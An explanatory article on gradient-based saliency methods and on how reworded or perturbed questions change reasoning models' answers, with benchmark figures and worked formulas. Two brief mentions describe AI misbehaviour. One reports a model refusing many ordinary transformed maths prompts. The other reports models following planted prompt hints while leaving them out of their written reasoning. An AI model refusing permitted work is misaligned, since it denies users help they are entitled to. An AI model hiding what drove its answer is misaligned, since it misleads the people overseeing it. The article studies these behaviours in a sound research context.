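# Gradient-based feature attribution as a test of how robust chain-of-thought answers are to rewording and perturbation

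## What is being tested when a question is reworded?

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by assigning each part of the input a number for its influence on that output. In a language model, the parts are the words of the prompt, or fragments of words, and each part's number is called its saliency score. Gradient-based methods compute these scores by measuring how fast the output would change if the model's internal representation of a word shifted slightly.

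Researchers mostly use saliency scores to explain one answer to one question, but they can also compare the scores across different wordings of the same question. A model that handles rewording steadily should give the same answer each time, and one might expect that answer to depend on the same words as before. In *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) made this comparison on small language models and reported steadier scores when the prompt demonstrated step-by-step reasoning. Steadier scores do not necessarily mean that the answers are steadier too.

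One of their test questions, about a coin, shows the difference. Both versions begin with a coin that is heads up and end by asking whether it still is. In between, the original has "Dayton flips the coin. Ray does not flip the coin." The reworded version has "Dayton flips the coin, but Ray does not." "Flip" here means turn over, not toss, so the coin ends up tails and the correct answer to both versions is no.

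### From text to answer

Before a language model processes the question, a program splits it into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a long list of numbers learned for that token during training. Gradient methods depend on this step because the embedding of a word such as "not" can be changed by one per cent, unlike the word itself.

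From the embeddings the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which is a raw score for that token as the next piece of text. If *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, the probability of that token is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

Suppose that after the words "The answer is" the logit for "no" is 5.1, the logit for "yes" is 5.0, and every other token has negligible probability. Then "no" has a probability of about 52%. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit, so it produces "no" every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it produces "no" in roughly 52 runs out of 100. Either way, the model then runs again with the chosen token added to its input.

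### Prompts with and without written reasoning

Few-shot prompting shows a model what to do by placing a few solved examples before the question. In standard prompting, the examples give only the answers. In chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the examples also show the steps. For the coin task, the two prompts contain the same eight questions. In one of them, Maybelle flips the coin and Shalonda does not. The standard prompt gives only the answer, no. The chain-of-thought prompt gives the reasoning first: only Maybelle flipped the coin, so it was flipped once, which is an odd number, and it must be tails up. A model that continues the pattern will write a similar passage about Dayton and Ray, called the reasoning trace, before it answers.

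Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting greatly improved accuracy on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic tasks, but only in models with around 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. When the examples put the reasoning after the answer, accuracy was about the same as under standard prompting, which is some evidence that the large models used the reasoning to produce the answer.

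Current reasoning models need no such examples, because their developers train them to write a long trace before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one recipe based on reinforcement learning, in which a training program samples many attempts at a problem and adjusts the model towards those that earn a reward. For the first version, R1-Zero, the reward depended on the correctness of the final answer and the layout of the response, but not on the content of the reasoning. The traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and came to include rechecked steps and alternative approaches. The finished model, R1, also learned from several thousand example traces. Few-shot examples consistently made R1 worse, so its developer, DeepSeek-AI, advises users to state the problem and the desired output format without examples.

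The same reversal appears in some smaller models. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested Mathstral-7B, a 2024 model tuned for mathematics, on school word problems. It solved 83.8% of them from the bare problem and at most 74.2% with human-written worked examples. Prompting still helped Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model of similar size, which went from 67.3% on the bare problem to about 80% with examples and 81.4% with only the phrase "Let's think step by step". So the 2023 study's contrast between standard and chain-of-thought prompting has no exact counterpart in a model that reasons by default, and the closest equivalent is the option in some models to turn the reasoning trace off.

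### Answer, trace and attribution

Rewording a question can change the final answer, the reasoning trace or the attribution, and one can change while another stays the same. Answer robustness means that the final answer changes little when the input changes, and attribution stability means that the saliency scores change little.

Rewording a question can change a model's trace without changing its answer. On the original wording, a model might count one flip, an odd number, and conclude that the coin is tails up. On the rewording, it might instead follow the coin from heads at the start to tails after Dayton flips it, and note that Ray leaves it there. The answer is no both times. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, measured such differences between traces, mainly across languages, but with a control in which two models answered questions in two English wordings.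 They scored each pair of traces for similarity as whole texts and for similarity step by step. Of the pairs in the top quarter for whole-text similarity, between 41% and 60% fell outside the top quarter for step-by-step similarity, so traces that look alike overall can differ a good deal in their steps.

Conversely, a trace can conclude that the coin is tails up, and the next line can still give the answer as yes. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) put models through eight rounds of objections from a simulated user. When Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning switched on, first abandoned a correct answer on two multiple-choice benchmarks, its trace still concluded in favour of that answer in about half of the cases. An objection is a much cruder intervention than a rewording, so the figure does not carry over to rewording, but it shows that a working model's answer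 can contradict its trace.

Attribution can also change while the model writes the same trace and answer word for word. For example, the highest score might fall on "flips" in the first wording and on "but" in the second. Conversely, the scores can stay nearly the same while the answer changes. In the example above, the logits were 5.1 for "no" and 5.0 for "yes". If the rewording swaps these values, greedy decoding produces "yes", yet the scores for "no" may barely change. A saliency score measures how steeply a logit responds to a token, whereas the answer depends on which logit is higher. Neither kind of stability logically guarantees the other, and only experiments can show whether they tend to occur together in practice.

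Even comparing the scores of the two versions requires first choosing which tokens to count. The original coin question contains a form of "flip" twice between its first and last sentences, and the reworded version contains it once, so the second "flip" in the original has no counterpart.

Attributions can be useful even when a model has written out its reasoning, because that reasoning may not show what determined the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers planted a hint in the prompt and models frequently followed it without mentioning it. The paper also notes that written reasoning tends to be more faithful on tasks where the model needs it to succeed.

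### Kinds of perturbation

Rewording is one perturbation among several, and they differ first of all in whether the correct answer survives.

| Perturbation | Applied to the coin question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "but Ray does not" replaces a full sentence | still no |
| Typing error | Dayton "flisp" the coin | still no |
| Irrelevant sentence | Ray's sister collects stamps | still no |
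| Changed fact or number | Ray flips the coin too | now yes |
| Missing fact | no word on what Ray does | none; the question has become unanswerable |
| Embedding noise | same words, with small random numbers added to their embeddings | still no |

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) sorts changes to the text into seven families. Six should not change the answer: rewording, typing noise, formatting, irrelevant sentences, padding and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, and the right response is to say so. Golsefid measures the size of a change as 1 − 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the combined length of the two texts. The rewording about Dayton and Ray scores 0.11. Deleting the word "not" from the original scores only 0.02 but changes the correct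 answer to yes. Because size doesn't show whether the meaning has changed, Golsefid uses a language model to check, for most kinds of change, that the altered text still means the same.

Typing errors look trivial to a human reader, but a misspelling can break a familiar word into rare or unusual token fragments (*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, 2026). For example, "flisp" may become two or three tokens, none of which corresponds to the original "flips". This mismatch makes saliency scores harder to compare.

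Some rewordings are much milder. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) replaces the names of characters in word problems, or turns "$5" into "5 dollars", and counts a failure whenever a model solves the original but misses the variant. It does not count cases where a model misses the original but solves the variant, although the answer has changed there too. Accuracy alone shows even less of this change, because losses and gains can cancel out.

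Changing the numbers in a question is a different test from rewording it, because a robust model then has to change its answer. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, propose a competition in distinguishing robust from brittle reasoning by inspecting models' internals. They write olympiad problems as short programs that compute the answer for each new set of numbers.

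Unlike the other perturbations, embedding noise does not correspond to any sentence. The words and the correct answer stay the same, provided the noise is too small to blur one word into another. Embedding noise is also the perturbation closest to the slight shift in an embedding that a gradient describes. A rewording is a larger change because it removes some tokens, inserts others and moves the rest to new positions.

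### Rewording and resampling

Perturbing a question changes the input, while resampling draws a new output from the same input. Under greedy decoding, the same prompt should always give the same text, so any difference between the outputs for two wordings comes from the wording. Under sampling, the difference can also come from the random draw.

*OmniSapiens* (2026), which presents a model for interpreting social behaviour, reports how often repeated traces for the same prompt reach the same answer, and how often a single sampled answer to a paraphrase matches a single sampled answer to the original. Sampling variation affects the second figure as well as the first. Suppose a model answers no to the coin question in 80% of samples, whichever wording it receives. Two independent draws then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so 32% of pairs disagree even though the wording has no effect.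 Only disagreement beyond that baseline counts against the model's robustness to rewording.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they did not resample an identical prompt in their English control, so ordinary variation between samples may account for part of the difference between the traces. Wu and colleagues tested rewording and sampling variation separately. They compared wordings under greedy decoding and, in another experiment, ran each unchanged question 20 times with sampling.

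Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, hold the trace fixed. They remove one piece of the question or the trace at a time and measure how probable the rest of the existing text remains. This explains a particular trace, such as one a user has on the screen, and takes far less computation than generating new ones. Applied to the coin question, it would estimate how much "Ray does not" contributes to the "no" at the end of that trace. It would not capture any different reasoning the model might have written if those words had been missing from the start.

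## How much do rewording and noise change the answers of current models?

Rewording a question typically lowers a current reasoning model's accuracy by a few points, and typing errors typically lower it more. *Magenta* (2026), which presents a system that pairs language models with a proof checker, tested rewording on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. A language model paraphrased every problem while keeping the quantities and the answer. K2-Horizon-375B, working without the proof checker, solved 90.0% of the original problems and 86.7% of the paraphrases. The 7-billion-parameter version fell from 80.0% to 70.0%. The competition has 30 problems, so the larger model solved one fewer and the smaller model three fewer, though more individual results may have changed, because gains and losses cancel out.

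### Changed answers behind a stable accuracy

The table shows an imaginary model that answers ten questions in two wordings.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 80% |
| Reworded | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 80% |

If a model gets two of ten questions wrong before rewording and a different two wrong after it, accuracy stays at 80%, but four answers have flipped between right and wrong. In general, if accuracy is *a* before rewording and *b* after it, the share of flipped questions can lie anywhere between |*a* − *b*| and the smaller of *a* + *b* and 2 − *a* − *b*. For two scores of 80%, that range is 0 to 40%. Counting flips also misses cases where the model replaces one wrong answer with another.

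*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Paraphrasing changed between 8% and 23% of the answers but had no detectable effect on any system's accuracy.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, express the same idea as a share of variance. Let *p*ᵢ be the fraction of wordings in which a model gets question *i* right, and *p* the fraction over all questions and wordings. Then

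*p*(1 − *p*) = variance of *p*ᵢ across questions + average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ).

The left side is the total variance of the right-or-wrong results. The first term on the right reflects some questions being harder than others, and the second reflects the same question being answered correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. In the table, *p* is 0.8, so the total is 0.16. Each of the four flipped questions has *p*ᵢ = 0.5 and contributes 0.25, so the second term, averaged over all ten questions, is 0.10. Wording therefore accounts for 62.5% of the variance, although the results for six of the ten questions never changed.

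Romanou and colleagues found this share to be roughly half for most of the open-weight models they tested, and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The figures cover typing errors and added text as well as paraphrases. They come from single runs and so include any random variation between samples, which makes them upper limits on the effect of the wording.

### Many wordings of one question

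Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, counted flips for 13 models without random sampling. Their questions came from four benchmarks:

- GSM8K: 989 grade-school word problems
- MATH-500: 152 competition problems
- SimpleQA: 1,129 short factual questions
- TruthfulQA: 511 questions that invite common misconceptions

GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question. The researchers discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. Their mismatch rate is the share of questions where the verdict for the original wording differs from the most common verdict across all wordings.

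GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording and 89.7% on average over all wordings, with a mismatch rate of 3.1%. Its mismatch rate on TruthfulQA was 9.1%. Smaller models were usually less consistent. Qwen3-1.7B had a mismatch rate of 23.1% on TruthfulQA, even though its accuracy was 16.9% both on the original wording and by majority verdict. TruthfulQA answers are labeled correct, incorrect or not attempted, and only about half of Qwen3-1.7B's mismatches involved a correct answer. In the rest, the model switched between an incorrect answer and no answer.

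A stricter measure counts a question as solved only if the model answers every wording correctly. By this measure, GPT-4.1's score on GSM8K falls from 94.0% to 70.0%. But some of the paraphrases may have changed the question. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs they examined, which leaves up to 7.6% of the paraphrases in doubt. With about 8.4 paraphrases per problem, nearly half of the problems (1 − 0.924^8.4) could have at least one doubtful paraphrase if these were spread at random, and one wrong answer is enough to fail the whole problem.

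The pattern across models also suggests that some paraphrases are faulty. Average accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points for all 13 models, which ranged from one with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-4.1. A shared set of faulty questions would produce similar losses in strong and weak models. When Faghih and colleagues required a second language model, GPT-5, to approve each paraphrase, GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%. Llama-3-8B's fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%. Some real sensitivity to wording therefore remains, but the headline figures probably overstate it for the strongest models on easy mathematics.

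*MathAdv* (2026) tests mathematical proof writing with problems reworded by human experts, which makes faulty rewordings less likely. Most models solved only the original version of a problem more often than only the reworded one. DeepSeek-R1 solved several problems only in the original version and none only in the reworded one. This one-sided pattern suggests that the original versions were easier for the models, perhaps because their training data contained similar ones.

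Other paraphrase tests have found losses of different sizes. Romanou and colleagues used six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the worst result from three kinds of paraphrase. Average scores fell by only 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5, by at most 1.2 for the open-weight models, and by 5.7 for GPT-5 with its internal reasoning set to the minimum. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two older 7-billion-parameter models lost between 6 and 10 points on school science questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases written by a language model may be easier for other models to read, because they replace varied human phrasing with standard language. If so, tests that use such paraphrases would underestimate the effect of how people really write.

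Rewording is most likely to flip an answer when two answers have nearly equal logits. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) measured the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" when MedGemma-4B answered questions about chest X-rays. For one image, "Is there pleural effusion?" gave "yes" a lead of 8.75, while "Is pleural fluid present?" put "no" ahead by 0.625. The average shift between paraphrases was 1.63, and 14.6% of answers flipped on a set of 158 questions. That rate is probably far above normal, because Sadanandan and Behzadan say they chose evaluation pairs with small initial gaps. On the standard question set, only 0.16% of pairs flipped.

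### Typing errors and added text

In 2024, Gan and colleagues showed that typing errors could lower the accuracy of models' reasoning, and this still happens with newer models. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* altered one letter in 10% of the words of each prompt, either replacing it with one from a neighbouring key or swapping it with the next letter. GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off, answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. Its average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with neighbouring-key errors and to 85.8% with swapped letters.

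Smaller models lost more accuracy, especially on mathematics. On samples of 1,000 GSM8K problems, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with neighbouring-key errors and to 56.9% with swapped letters. Inserting fillers such as "um" and "you know" lowered accuracy only to 84.0%, so longer text alone does not explain the loss.

Some of these errors changed the problem itself. If swapped digits turn 16 into 61, a model that calculates correctly will get an answer that the test marks as wrong. Among word problems that four open-weight models had solved without errors in the text, swapping characters made 77% of the answers wrong when the swaps involved a number and 33% when they did not. The 33% figure is the better measure of how these models handle misspelled words, and it is still high.

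Romanou and colleagues found losses of a similar size on multiple-choice questions. They tried several small changes to words, including typing errors, extra spaces and the removal of common words, and recorded the most damaging one for each benchmark. On average, scores fell by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. The open-weight models lost between 7.1 and 9.4 points, so the commercial models had no clear advantage. A typical error would do less damage, since these figures reflect only the worst change for each benchmark. However, real messages can contain several kinds of error at once, and some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3-8B's score on one benchmark by up to about 45%.

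The 2023 benchmark GSM-IC, an early test of distraction, added irrelevant sentences to grade-school word problems and showed that the models of the time often failed to ignore them. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* reused these problems with four open-weight models to see where misspellings do harm. Misspelling the sentences needed for the answer lowered scores by 21.0 points, while misspelling the irrelevant ones lowered them by 2.5 points, a drop too small to distinguish from zero. This shows that the models did not depend on the exact spelling of the irrelevant sentences, but it does not measure the effect of including those sentences, because they were present in both cases.

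*Brittlebench* gives a rough idea of that loss for newer models. Romanou and colleagues added material such as a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement to the prompt. The most damaging addition lowered scores by an average of 1.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.8 for GPT-5, 0.8 for Qwen3-32B and 14.8 for the older Llama-3.1-8B. These additions are less misleading than a sentence containing a plausible but irrelevant number, so the figures may understate the effect of the distractors in GSM-IC.

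Noise can also enter through the worked examples in a prompt. In the NoRa benchmark (Zhou et al., 2024), the reasoning in these examples includes irrelevant or incorrect steps. This kind of noise matters less for models such as DeepSeek-R1, which work better without examples.

### Rewrites that make the problem harder

A rewritten question can have the same correct answer as the original but take more work to answer, so a lower score on it does not by itself show that the model is sensitive to phrasing.

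*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) generated new versions of word problems by changing the names and numbers. Accuracy varied considerably between versions, and fell when the researchers added a clause that looked relevant but was not. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, which may explain part of a result that critics of language models often cite as evidence of pattern matching. *RePro* (2026) looked for such causes in a set of rewritten competition problems. The loss of accuracy had almost no correlation with how different the text looked, how long it was, or how much its numbers had changed. It correlated weakly with the length of the solution, which suggests that some rewrites were harder to solve.

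*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 reversible transformations to the text of AIME problems without changing the mathematics, such as reversing the word order or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. Each prompt explained how to undo the change, and the model had to decode the question before solving it. This is a very different task from understanding a paraphrase. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely handled the changes, while open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts, which lowers its score but reveals little about its reasoning.

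Some of the most dramatic figures come from rewritten coding problems, and these need particularly careful interpretation. *Chain-of-Code Collapse* (Roh, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), also known as *Break-The-Chain*, used a small language model to rewrite 100 programming exercises in several ways. One kind of rewrite turned the exercise into a story, and another added distracting constraints, such as a statement that the input is a palindrome. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how well each kind kept the original logic, giving stories 8.89 out of 10 but distracting constraints only 3.82. Many of the rewrites with distracting constraints had therefore probably changed the task.

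The paper's best-known result is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 90.0% to 47.9% when the exercises contained distracting constraints. However, the same paper also reports 36.4% on easy exercises, 24.0% on medium ones and 11.8% on hard ones, which cannot average to 47.9% because all three are lower.

The reported improvements have the same fault. The percentages in the breakdown fit a set of 33 easy, 50 medium and 17 hard exercises, which makes it possible to recount the story versions:

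| Model | Original | Story version, as reported | Story version, recounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 97.4% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 88% | 91.2% | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90% | 63.4% | 41% |

On the recount, turning the exercise into a story helped none of the three models. They still differ greatly in how much they lost, but the exact losses are too uncertain to rely on.

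### The same perturbation with and without a reasoning trace

Few studies give one model the same perturbed questions both with and without a reasoning trace. For paraphrases, the best evidence comes from Faghih and colleagues, who ran six sizes of Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off. The results for the largest, Qwen3-32B, were:

| Benchmark | Thinking | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, average over wordings | Mismatch rate |
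|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | off | 94.2% | 88.9% | 4.1% |
| | on | 95.4% | 90.5% | 3.1% |
| MATH-500 | off | 92.5% | 87.7% | 6.2% |
| | on | 100% | 97.1% | 2.1% |
| TruthfulQA | off | 65.2% | 61.3% | 13.7% |
| | on | 81.8% | 80.3% | 9.5% |
| SimpleQA | off | 4.2% | 4.0% | 15.0% |
| | on | 3.8% | 3.3% | 20.5% |

Thinking lowered the mismatch rate at all six model sizes on GSM8K, MATH-500 and TruthfulQA, but raised it at four of the six on SimpleQA. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, which a model cannot work out if it never learned them. Most of the changes on SimpleQA were between a wrong answer and no answer.

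Much of the gain in steadiness may reflect the gain in accuracy, since a model that solves nearly every problem has few wrong answers to give. On GSM8K, where thinking raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by only about one point, the mismatches fell from roughly 40 problems to 30. The comparison is also imperfect because a model can still write a few lines of working with thinking off, so the test compares long traces with short or absent ones. The two modes also had different numbers of usable questions on the factual benchmarks, for example 388 against 275 on TruthfulQA.

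More capable models tend to be steadier in any case. Faghih and colleagues found this across model sizes, and *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found it when varying the prompt but not the question. Comparing two different models therefore cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) reports that rewritten theorem statements hurt reasoning models less than non-reasoning ones. The first-attempt score of one reasoning model, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, fell only from 58.9% to 56.0%. But the two groups were different models, which also differed in training and ability.

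The evidence that reasoning helps is much weaker for typing errors. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points. The figures for the two GPT models cover the four benchmarks in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, and those for Claude cover the six in *Brittlebench*.

| Model | Perturbation | Loss without reasoning | Loss with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | neighbouring-key errors | 5.3 | 5.3 |
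| GPT-4o | swapped letters | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | neighbouring-key errors | 9.3 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | swapped letters | 5.0 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | typing errors, missing common words, extra spaces | 2.8 | 2.4 |

Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's accuracy on clean GSM8K problems from 42% to 90%, but swapped letters lowered it to 70%. Without reasoning, accuracy stayed near 40% despite the swaps, but this stability has little value because the model was already failing most of the problems.

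The result for GPT-5.4 is harder to dismiss because its accuracy on clean text was almost the same in both modes. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* suggests that a long trace carries an early misreading through more steps. The experiment could not test this explanation because GPT-5.4's internals are not public. Each benchmark also contributed only 100 questions, so the extra 5.4-point loss from neighbouring-key errors is about 22 questions out of 400.

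Claude Opus 4.5 showed a small benefit in the other direction. Romanou and colleagues also had GPT-5 grade Claude's reasoning traces. The grades fell when the questions contained errors, and traces with higher grades more often led to correct answers. Noise in the question can damage the reasoning as well as the final answer, which limits how much reasoning can help keep the answer correct.

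## How is a token's influence computed from a gradient?

The calculation starts from text the model has already written. For the coin question, a program gives the model the prompt, the reasoning trace if there is one, and the words "The answer is", and records the logit of the next token, "no". It then works backward through the model to find how quickly that logit changes with each number in each input embedding. For each token, these rates of change form the gradient *g*, a list as long as the token's embedding *x*. Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, so the program then reduces each gradient to a single number, the saliency score.

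The backward step gives the gradients of all the input tokens at once, so it takes little time. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports one example in which it took 0.027 seconds and the forward run took 0.069 seconds. The trace stays fixed throughout, so a question token's score leaves out its influence on the trace's content.

Researchers can also differentiate the logarithm of the answer's probability instead of its logit. The two behave differently, because the logit of "no" can rise without making "no" any more likely if the logit of "yes" rises just as much. The gradient of the log-probability takes the competing tokens into account:

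∇log *p*ₙₒ = ∇*z*ₙₒ − Σⱼ *p*ⱼ ∇*z*ⱼ.

In the earlier example, "no" had a probability of 52% and "yes" had nearly all the rest. The formula then reduces to 0.48 × (∇*z*ₙₒ − ∇*z*ᵧₑₛ). If "no" had a probability of 99%, the factor would be 0.01. Scores based on log-probability therefore shrink as the answer's probability rises, even when the tokens keep the same relative importance.

Log-probabilities also make it easy to explain an answer of several tokens, because the tokens' log-probabilities sum to that of the whole answer. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu et al., 2026) sums them over the whole response, including the reasoning, and explains the total. The alternative is to compute separate scores for each answer token and average them.

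### Gradient norm and gradient × input

Suppose a token's embedding has only two numbers, *x* = (1, 2), and the gradient of the logit for "no" is *g* = (3, −1). Raising the first number by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.03, and raising the second by 0.01 lowers the logit by 0.01.

The gradient norm adds up the slopes and ignores their signs:

*S* = ‖*g*‖₁ = |3| + |−1| = 4.

If every number in the embedding can move by up to 0.01 in either direction, the logit can change by at most about 0.04. The score is never negative, so it measures how sensitive the logit is to the token, but not whether the token favours "no" or counts against it. Some researchers use the ordinary length of the gradient instead, here √10 ≈ 3.16.

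Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding and keeps the signs:

*S* = *g*·*x* = 3 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 1.

Stretching the embedding by 1% would raise the logit by 0.01. If the gradient stayed constant as the embedding shrank to zero, the logit would fall by 1. A positive score therefore means that the token raises the logit compared with an embedding of zeros, and a negative score means that it lowers it. The logit can still depend strongly on a token whose score is zero. With a gradient of (2, −1), the two products cancel and gradient × input gives 0, although the gradient's L1 norm is 3.

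### Why one answer and not the other

If the logit for "yes" has the gradient (2, −1), much of what changes the logit for "no" also changes the one for "yes", so the plain scores for "no" overstate how much the token can change the answer. A contrastive score instead uses the gradient of the difference between two logits, the target's minus the foil's. The target is the answer the model chose, and the foil is one it did not choose.

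| | "No" | "Yes" | "No" instead of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, −1) | (2, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Gradient norm | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both contrastive scores are 1. For gradient × input, the contrastive score always equals the difference between the two plain scores, and its sign shows which answer the token favours. The contrastive norm is never negative, so it can't show this, and it equals the difference between the plain norms here only by coincidence. If the gradients for "no" and "yes" were (3, −1) and (−3, 1), the plain norms would both be 4, a difference of 0, but the contrastive norm would be 8.

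*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) introduced these scores because plain ones were uninformative for next-word prediction. When GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", gradient × input typically gives the highest score to "from", the token just before the prediction. That word explains why a verb ending in "-ing" follows, but many such verbs would fit. With "crying" as the foil, "dog" stands out, and with "walking" as the foil, "stop" does.

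To test the idea more widely, Yin and Neubig used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs, one grammatical and one not. They chose 12 of its 67 grammatical paradigms and wrote rules to pick out the word that determines which version is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" rules out "herself". They compared these words with the scores from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion).

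They measured the agreement in three ways. An example from *NormXLogit* (2024), which proposes another attribution method, helps explain them. In "Karla thinks about it", "Karla" is the evidence for "thinks" over "think", and the four words have scores of 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1.

- The dot product adds up the scores of the evidence words, which gives 0.3.
- "Probes needed" counts the words that rank above the first evidence word. Only "about" does, so the count is 1.
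- The reciprocal rank is one divided by the position of the first evidence word. "Karla" is second, so it is 1/2. The average over many sentences is the mean reciprocal rank.

On average, contrastive scores agreed better with the evidence than plain scores, which did not always beat random numbers. The detailed results depend a lot on position. The table gives GPT-2's mean reciprocal ranks (higher is better) for two kinds of sentence.

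| Example | Evidence | Plain gradient × input | Contrastive gradient × input | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Phillip was lifting this mouse" (not "mice") | "this", directly before | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| "This person shouldn't criticize this upset child" (not "children") | "this", one word further back | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Adding one adjective takes the plain score from nearly perfect to worse than random. It did well on the first kind of sentence because it favours the preceding token, which is the right one there. The paper lists results for 11 of the 12 paradigms, and all 11 follow this pattern in GPT-2. Both contrastive gradient scores did better in the seven paradigms where the evidence was on average at least two words back, and worse in the four where it was usually the word just before.

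With GPT-Neo, contrastive gradient × input had the higher mean reciprocal rank in only three of the 11 paradigms. The advantage of contrastive scores therefore depends on the model as well as on the distance to the evidence.

Yin and Neubig also tested whether the scores help people predict a model's behaviour. Ten graduate students made a total of 4,000 judgements about which of two words GPT-2 had preferred as the next word in a sentence. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with plain gradient × input and 65.6% with the contrastive version. Across the methods tested, contrastive versions raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, a barely statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.050).

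A contrastive score also requires a sensible foil. For a yes-or-no question, the foil is the other answer, but a word problem whose answer is 42 has no obvious foil, and the choice of foil can change the explanation as much as it does in the barking dog example.

### Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad

A gradient describes how the model behaves only very close to the actual input, so it can miss an input's influence where the output has levelled off. Suppose a function equals *x* up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger *x*. At *x* = 2 its slope is zero, so both the gradient norm and gradient × input are zero, even though setting *x* to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, calls this problem gradient saturation.

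Integrated gradients, the method introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), repairs it by measuring the slope at many points along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline input *x*′, which stands for the absence of information, to the actual input *x*. For text, the baseline can be an embedding of zeros. The score for entry *i* is the distance travelled times the average slope along the way:

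IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα.

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which matches the actual change in the output. In a language model, a token's score is the sum of the scores for each entry of its embedding.

The scores of all the tokens sum to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that this property, called completeness, gives the size and sign of a score a definite meaning. If the logit for "no" is 5.1 on the coin question and 2.1 on the baseline, the scores sum to 3. By this accounting, a token with a score of −0.5 has lowered the logit by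 0.5.

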